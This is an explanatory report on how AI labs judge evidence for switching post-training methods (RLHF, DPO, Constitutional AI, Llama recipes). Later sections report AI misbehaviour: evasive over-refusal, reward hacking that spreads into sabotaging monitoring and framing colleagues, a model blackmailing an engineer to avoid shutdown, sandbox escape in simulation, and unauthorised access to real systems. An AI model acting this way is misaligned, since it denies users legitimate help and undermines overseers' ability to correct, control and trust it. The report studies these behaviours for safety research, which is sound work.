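# What evidence justifies a lab switching its post-training method

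## Post-training methods and the evidence used to choose between them

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining, and it shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so if it is given an instruction to write a short story, it may produce three more instructions to write stories. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that writes the story.

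In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert sorts the methods into three families. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. In preference learning, it learns from judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is rewarded when its response passes an automatic check, such as matching the correct answer or passing a test.

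Since 2022, labs have repeatedly replaced their post-training methods, based on evidence that varies widely in kind and strength. Judging that evidence requires some knowledge of how the methods work.

### The original recipe

Most later post-training recipes modify one that OpenAI published in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained from the base model GPT-3 in three steps.

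1. SFT. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. A reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A second network learned to give each response a score, such that the gap between two scores predicts which response a labeller would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

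The three steps together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The last step maximises this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones it was trained on, so without the penalty the model would learn to produce strange responses that score well but are bad. This is one form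 of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

PPO is demanding to run. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it uses four models at once: the model being trained, the reward model, the frozen reference model, and a value model. The value model estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one.

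### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective has a known exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor, $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

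$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A preference judgement compares two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a reward that anyone can read off the model itself: how much more likely the model has become to give this response than the reference was. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implicit reward where the reward model's score used to stand, and trains on the preference pairs directly:

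$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. $\Delta(y)$ is the log-probability that the model in training gives response $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

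One invented pair shows the arithmetic. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and let each model's log-probability for a response be the sum over its tokens.

| Response | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −44 | −47 | −3 |

The difference between the two changes is 5, and $\beta$ times 5 is 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.62, so the model's implicit reward predicts the labeller's choice with 62% confidence. The loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. At the start of training, the two models were identical, so the difference was 0, the confidence was 50% and the loss was 0.69. If the difference had been −5 instead, the loss would be 0.97 and the next correction would be stronger.

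DPO's loss can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose the model's log-probabilities were −43 and −50 instead. Both responses would be less likely than under the reference, but the difference would still be 5 and the loss 0.47. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes this displacement as a possible reason why reinforcement learning can outperform plain DPO, since the lost probability has to go to responses that nobody rated. Another possible reason is that DPO is usually off-policy, meaning that it trains on responses from other models or earlier versions, while PPO is on-policy and trains on responses the model has just produced.

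Rafailov and colleagues' evidence for DPO was encouraging, but it came from models with at most 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. For dialogue, they tried a public PPO model but found no setting in which it beat its own base model, so they compared DPO with a different method as a stand-in for PPO.

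### Four things a lab can change

A lab that changes its method may change the source of judgements, the reward, the optimiser, or the order of stages. Judgements can come from paid contractors, users who click a thumbs-up, another language model, or a program that checks answers. The reward is the quantity that training pushes up, and a lab might switch from a reward model's score to a verifiable reward. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns rewards or preferences into new model weights. Examples are PPO, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The order of stages includes what comes first, what repeats, and whether one model goes through all the stages or several specialised models are trained and then merged.

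A lab that adopts a new optimiser usually also has fresher data and a better base model, so it can't tell from a higher score which change caused the improvement. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, comparing two releases gives very little evidence about the optimiser, and isolating its effect requires a comparison that holds the other factors fixed.

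### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so a lab can easily run it on both an old and a new model, but some benchmarks compare models much more reliably than others. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested 30 benchmarks on 375 open-weight models, and measured how well each one separates better models from worse ones and how much its scores vary between training steps. Benchmarks with a high ratio of separation to variation gave more reliable answers in small experiments, which labs use to make many of their choices.

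The usual error bar also leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, the random starting condition of a run. The standard margin for its 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 percentage points, which covers only chance in which questions are in the test. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. If a lab trains once with each method and sees a five-point gain on such a test, the gain may be due to chance.

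Leaked test questions are another concern. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that, across 47 public models, leakage raises scores fairly evenly and seldom changes the ranking. This finding is less reassuring for a choice between post-training methods, because *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that post-training can bring back the effect of leaked material after further pretraining has hidden it, adding up to 4 points. Models that had seen the leaked questions gained an advantage only on the leaked benchmark after SFT, but gained one on clean benchmarks as well after GRPO.

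**Human preference tests.** People see two responses and pick one, or rate each, and the lab reports a win rate or an average. This is direct evidence of what people like on open-ended tasks that no benchmark can score, but weaker evidence of quality. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested it on questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first resisted the wrong answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the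 version with no special instructions, but users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

A model can have both a high win rate and a high rate of harmful answers, even when the judges are experts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians for *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026). The model the clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third in preference. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them. Public voting sites add the risk of selective reporting. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer that privately tested ten variants on Chatbot Arena and published the best gained about 100 points.

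**Red-teaming.** Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. A failure they can reproduce proves that the model is capable of it. How informative a clean result is depends on how common the harm is, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a lab thinks its model is equally likely to cause some harm on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that chance only to about 44%. For very rare harms, no prompt set of feasible size helps much.

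Claims that a new method is safer than the old one usually rest on attack success rates, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons fail because the two rates count different things (for example, one attempt per prompt against the best of many) or because the judge of success is inaccurate. Results also vary with the base model and random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained models on 25 data recipes, each with three base models and two seeds, and tested them with prompts meant to get round safety training. The recipe accounted for a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the base model for 2.7 and the seed for 2.1. The base model and seed together account for about 3.4 points, so in a comparison of one model per recipe, they add about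 as much variation as the recipe does.

A lab can measure exactly how much compute a post-training method uses. DPO was appealing partly because it uses less than PPO. It needs two models instead of four and no sampling during training. Using less compute is a good reason to switch once other evidence shows that the new method is no worse.

**Training stability.** A stable method finishes its runs without the model degenerating, and tolerates small changes in its settings. Instability wastes money and makes results hard to repeat. But stability depends partly on the team using the method. Rafailov and colleagues' failed PPO baseline may reflect a badly trained model more than a bad algorithm. According to Lambert, DPO took some months to catch on while people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

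In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) give ease of organising the work as one reason for the spread of multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which trains one model on its own responses to match several specialist models, token by token. Separate teams can build the specialists in parallel. Ease of organisation is evidence that a lab will be able to carry out a method, which may matter a great deal to a large organisation, but it is not evidence of how the resulting model will behave.

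**Expert impression.** Researchers also judge a new model by using it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied this practice, which users call vibe-testing, and found that people mostly test for qualities they think benchmarks miss. It also found that tailoring the prompts and criteria to a particular user can change which model wins. Impressions are therefore useful for noticing problems nobody thought to measure, but they are weak evidence that a model is better in general.

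### InstructGPT as an example

Ouyang and colleagues reported most of these kinds of evidence. Their main measure was human preference. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons are between models with post-training and a model without any. The comparison with SFT alone is more useful for choosing a method, and InstructGPT won it 73.4% of the time (±2).

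The labellers who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so the model might only have learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group who had supplied none, and those labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Labellers in the first group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even a model that perfectly matched one labeller's preferences would often produce outputs that another liked less.

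On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic language. Among the post-trained models, the one trained only with SFT was the least toxic, though Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its responses were short or degenerate. Tests for social bias showed no improvement. There is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning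 made the model more likeable, but almost none that it made the model safer than SFT did. Labellers had prioritised helpfulness when they judged training data, and the finished model mostly did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues' ideas for later work included an adversarial search for the model's worst behaviour.

After PPO, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called these drops an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining updates into the PPO updates made the drops smaller on every dataset and lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered reward a lot and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

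Compute and stability also affected the decision. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because it saved compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the full PPO run took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Because the two stages together used under 2% of the compute for pretraining, replacing a poorly chosen method would have taken relatively little compute.

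Some models are now trained with more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts reinforcement learning compute at about 5% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 (measured in GPU-hours), more than 1.7 times pretraining compute for Reflection's Beam in October 2026, and an estimated four times for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small a month later.

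### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Timbers's survey lists the main public recipes in order. Several use rejection sampling, which means generating many responses and keeping only the best-scoring ones.

| Date | Model and developer | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | SFT, then repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
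| July 2024 | Llama 3, Meta | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3, Ai2 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | SFT on reasoning examples, large-scale reinforcement learning, SFT on filtered outputs, more reinforcement learning |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi | SFT, about six specialist models, MOPD |
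| April 2026 | V4, DeepSeek | More than ten specialist models, MOPD |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA | SFT, two rounds of MOPD with more than ten specialists |

The last three rows do not show a consensus. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1, also from June 2026, by training three specialists with reinforcement learning, combining them through SFT on their outputs, and finishing with another round of reinforcement learning. Moonshot's January report on Kimi K2.5 did not mention MOPD, but Lambert says in *Training Overview* that Kimi K3 was using it with nine specialists by July. In the November talk, Lambert said that OpenAI's latest GPT models used it too.

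## Anthropic replaces human harm labels with AI feedback

OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. A month after OpenAI published its method, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a version of RLHF that included this training. The resulting models were harder to misuse but also evasive. Anthropic responded by using a language model instead of people to label which responses were harmful.

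### How human labels produced evasive models

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of judgements from crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks. For helpfulness, workers asked a model for help and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the *more harmful* of the two at each turn.

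The team chose this arrangement to explore the models' weaknesses thoroughly. But it made conversations get worse as they went on, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a good response to a harmful request. A model could earn a high harmlessness score just by saying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

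Bai and colleagues also measured how far the two goals conflict by training reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and the reverse was also true. Models trained on a mixture learned both goals, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

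Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. To solve it more fully, the team proposed collecting new harm labels by having workers pick the best response instead of the worst. A model trained on these labels might explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it.

### How Constitutional AI works

For Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had people write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a language model apply them. The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests.

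1. Critique and revision. The helpful model responds to a red-team prompt. It then gets an instruction to critique its response under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and another to rewrite the response accordingly. This happens four times per prompt. In one example, the first response recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the critique identifies an invasion of privacy, and the revision advises against it. There were 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest.
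2. SFT. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions. To keep it helpful, the training data also includes the helpful model's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.
3. AI labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-team prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model, sees the conversation, a principle and the two responses as options A and B, and its probabilities for the two options become the label.
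4. Reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from 182,831 AI judgements of harm and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. From there on, training is the same as in RLHF.

The labels in step 3 are probabilities and not simple verdicts. If $p$ is the feedback model's probability for A, after rescaling so that A and B add up to one, the usual loss for the reward model becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

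where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the gap $r_A - r_B$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.67 therefore asks for a gap of about 0.7, while a label of 1 rewards an ever larger gap. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

Anthropic also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. This made it strongly favor one option, with $p$ close to 0 or 1, and the models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results of the settings they tried. In the formula above, that limits the target gap to about 0.4.

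Some parts of the method contributed little to the measured results. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they revised their responses without a critique. Adding more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. The team kept the critiques because they might make the process more transparent. They kept the range of principles because it should make responses more varied, though they did not measure this variety.

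### What the comparison found

The main evidence came from crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations and chose between two models' responses at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots. The team converted these into Elo scores, in which only the differences between models are meaningful. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

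Models trained with AI feedback scored significantly higher on harmlessness than models trained with RLHF, including the one trained on human harm labels. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive. SFT on the revisions alone produced a model that was less harmful than the purely helpful model but more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels.

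All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and settings, which makes this a better comparison than most between post-training methods. But it did not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. The judges were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who produced the human harm labels for the earlier project had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels probably rewarded evasion. The model trained on them was therefore marked down for behavior it had probably learned from them. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, which the team attributes to growing evasiveness.

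A second measure supports that reading. The team trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and used it to score responses to 64 held-out red-team prompts. By this measure, the model trained on human harm labels and the models trained with AI feedback all became steadily less harmful during training.

The AI-feedback runs also started reinforcement learning from a different model, one fine-tuned on revisions, while the RLHF runs started from a pretrained model. The experiment shows that the new pipeline as a whole, with principles that discourage evasion, beat the old pipeline with labels that encouraged it. New human labels, collected as the April paper had proposed, would have shown how much of the gain came from using AI, but the December paper did not include them.

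The saving in human labour is much clearer. The new pipeline used no human judgements of harm, although people still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, the principles and many of the prompts. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label less than one cent. At those later prices, the 182,831 harm comparisons would cost at least $180,000 with human labels and under $2,000 with AI labels. AI labels also make it quicker to change the objective, since a team can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring anyone. The Elo scores suggest that the new pipeline was at least as good as the old one, so these savings were a good reason to switch.

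Bai and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the method could make models robust against determined attackers, and whether AI labels could also replace human judgements of helpfulness. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback might deploy models that people have not observed closely enough.

### Do AI labels pass on the labelling model's errors?

One objection to AI feedback is that the trained model will inherit the faults of the model that labelled its data. Lambert gives a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors remain, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever they wrongly favour. For example, researchers have found that language models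 used as judges favour their own writing.

*Constitutional AI* reports a mild failure in which models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most responses to red-team prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged the improvement only by reading samples.

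Bai and colleagues had tested AI judgements beforehand on 438 pairs of responses. When their largest models wrote out their reasoning, they scored almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But Anthropic's researchers had written the test and decided the right answers, so a high score shows agreement with them, not necessarily with anyone else.

The best reply is that human labels have systematic errors too. Anthropic's models became evasive because the instructions to crowdworkers were flawed, and the workers followed them in tens of thousands of labels. A flawed principle is easier to find, because anyone can read it, and takes less work to correct. Human judges also evaluated the finished models, so an error that was obvious to people would probably have lowered the scores. This reply is weaker for errors that crowdworkers would also miss, which become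 more likely as models do work that few people can assess. Lambert reports that later studies got the best results by sending hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model.

### What models learn from cheating in training

AI feedback changed who judges a response. By 2025, much of the concern at Anthropic was about verifiable rewards, such as code tests that a model can pass by cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in the company's training environments.

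Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team first taught a model several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents describing them. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Finally, it ran six evaluations of unrelated misbehaviour, such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. The synthetic documents alone did not make Anthropic's model misbehave more, but its misbehaviour rose after it learned to cheat.

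After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming work, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A lab that tested only in chat would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the misbehavior.

Changing the training prompts was a more effective remedy. Inoculation prompting adds permission to cheat to the prompts during training and leaves it out when the model is in use. Strict prohibitions on cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit.

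Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting*, mostly averaging results over at least five training runs with different seeds. In one setting, they fine-tuned a small model entirely on code that passed the visible test by cheating. Training with inoculation prompts made the model cheat less and write more correct solutions than training without them. With two of the four prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than before training. Prompts that strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training usually worked best.

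But the wording can matter a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. These experiments also used SFT, whereas Anthropic's problem arose in reinforcement learning. Anthropic notes that parallel work by Azarbal and colleagues found a benefit in reinforcement learning too, but that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

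Golechha and colleagues' reproduction gives more reason for caution. They used open-weight models from two families, and most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. After training on the synthetic documents and then on the coding tasks, one 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of tests in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its seed. In two of the four models, unlike in Anthropic's, the documents alone raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. The team also tried six variants of the training prompt, with one run each, and found no clear benefit from inoculation. On two of the evaluations, the highest rates of misbehaviour came from runs with inoculation prompts. Because results varied so much between seeds, six single runs can't show whether inoculation helps.

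Inoculation may also hide some of the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 eight times on insecure code, under a prompt that described the model as a malicious assistant. The models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) also warns that the original phrase, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back. A lab that adopts inoculation prompting therefore needs to test its models under many prompts, including ones that resemble the inoculation.

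Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) focuses on removing opportunities to cheat during training. The company says that in February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a new model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. The account does not compare production models trained with and without inoculation prompts, so it offers no evidence of how much the prompts help in a released model.

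Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor the public Claude models did so to the same degree. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the research post on the experiment, found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and describes its misconduct as a pursuit of reward within the task at hand. Because Anthropic picked the environments for their faults, the result shows what concentrated cheating can do to a model, but not how much cheating a normal training run can contain before similar behavior appears.

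### Training on reasons

Anthropic also changed its written principles. Claude's earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, puts more weight on judgement. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic tries to explain its reasoning so that the model can act well in situations that no rule anticipates.

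*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence for teaching reasons. The work began after the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training at the time was chat without tool use, and the team concluded that it had not covered situations where the model acts on its own. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

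| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The key comparison is between the second and third rows. In both datasets the model always declines the unethical option, so the difference is in how it responds. Repeating some of the comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results. The team generated the better responses with an added instruction, which it removed before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully, be transparent, oppose deception and defer to human decisions. The responses therefore differed in more than whether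 they gave reasons, and the team's view that reasons made the difference is plausible but not proven.

The last row is more impressive because its training data is very different from the test. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the test. The model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution.

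Kutasov and colleagues also found a case of the labelling problem. Selecting training examples with the reward model Anthropic was then using for RLHF worked even worse than using the examples in the second row. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of how to behave in such scenarios. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the successful advice data when given the relevant part of the constitution. So a model's errors need not carry over in full if it works from good written guidance.

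In a separate experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Related research covered in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* found that explaining the values behind rules works better than listing rules alone. Models trained only on rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour.

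Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original misbehaviour tests. But Anthropic also improved its other training data, environments and rewards over the same period, so the released models' scores can't show how much the reasons contributed. A near-zero score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

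The newer training has not removed the problem. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. When Anthropic investigated, it found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning involved, but it could not identify a single root cause.

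## Meta moves from PPO to DPO and back to online reinforcement learning

Meta changed the optimiser, whereas Anthropic kept reinforcement learning as the last stage and replaced the source of its harm judgements. Meta used PPO for Llama 2 in July 2023, switched to DPO for Llama 3 a year later, and returned to reinforcement learning for Llama 4 in April 2025. It explained each switch in a few sentences and published no measurements for either.

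### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

Many of Meta's researchers on *Llama 2* (2023) at first preferred SFT to reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for instability. Meta stopped collecting example responses at 27,540, after a check of 180 examples suggested that the model's responses were often as good as the human-written ones. A model that imitates people also learns from their worst examples and can't write better than the best of them, whereas annotators can recognise a better response than they could write. Meta therefore focused on preference judgements and collected more than 1.4 million.

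The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict and a single model might do poorly at both. Each was the more accurate on its own subject. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of helpfulness pairs, and the safety model on 64.5% of safety pairs. Where annotators had called one response "significantly better", agreement rose to 80.7% and 94.3%. For PPO, the team combined the two scores with a simple rule:

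$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. An unsafe response to an untagged prompt received its full helpfulness score if its safety score was 0.15 or higher.

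Meta trained five successive versions, V1 to V5, and used only rejection sampling through V4. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. Meta then trained both the largest model and the smaller ones to imitate the chosen responses. After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. The main difference is that PPO updates the model at every step, so each new batch of responses comes from a slightly better model, while rejection sampling generates a whole round of responses from the model as it was at the start of the round.

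Rejection sampling had at least one side effect. V3, trained only on samples from V2, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team began to include the best samples from all earlier versions and reports that this helped considerably, but gives no figures.

The researchers first compared candidates within a round using scores from their latest reward models, and later confirmed the major versions with human judges. On the reward models' scores, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3. Llama 2 had been trained to score well on reward models, so the team also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters compared helpfulness on about 4,000 prompts and saw almost no difference between the two. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost about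 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and the raters often disagreed with each other.

This is good evidence that repeated rounds improved the model, but weak evidence for any particular optimiser. Llama 2 passed ChatGPT on Meta's own measure before the team added PPO, and each version had newer preference data and a better reward model than the last.

Meta had more than 350 people red-team Llama 2, testing only its English outputs. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Human raters also judged responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found that Llama 2 broke safety rules about as often as rival models, or less often.

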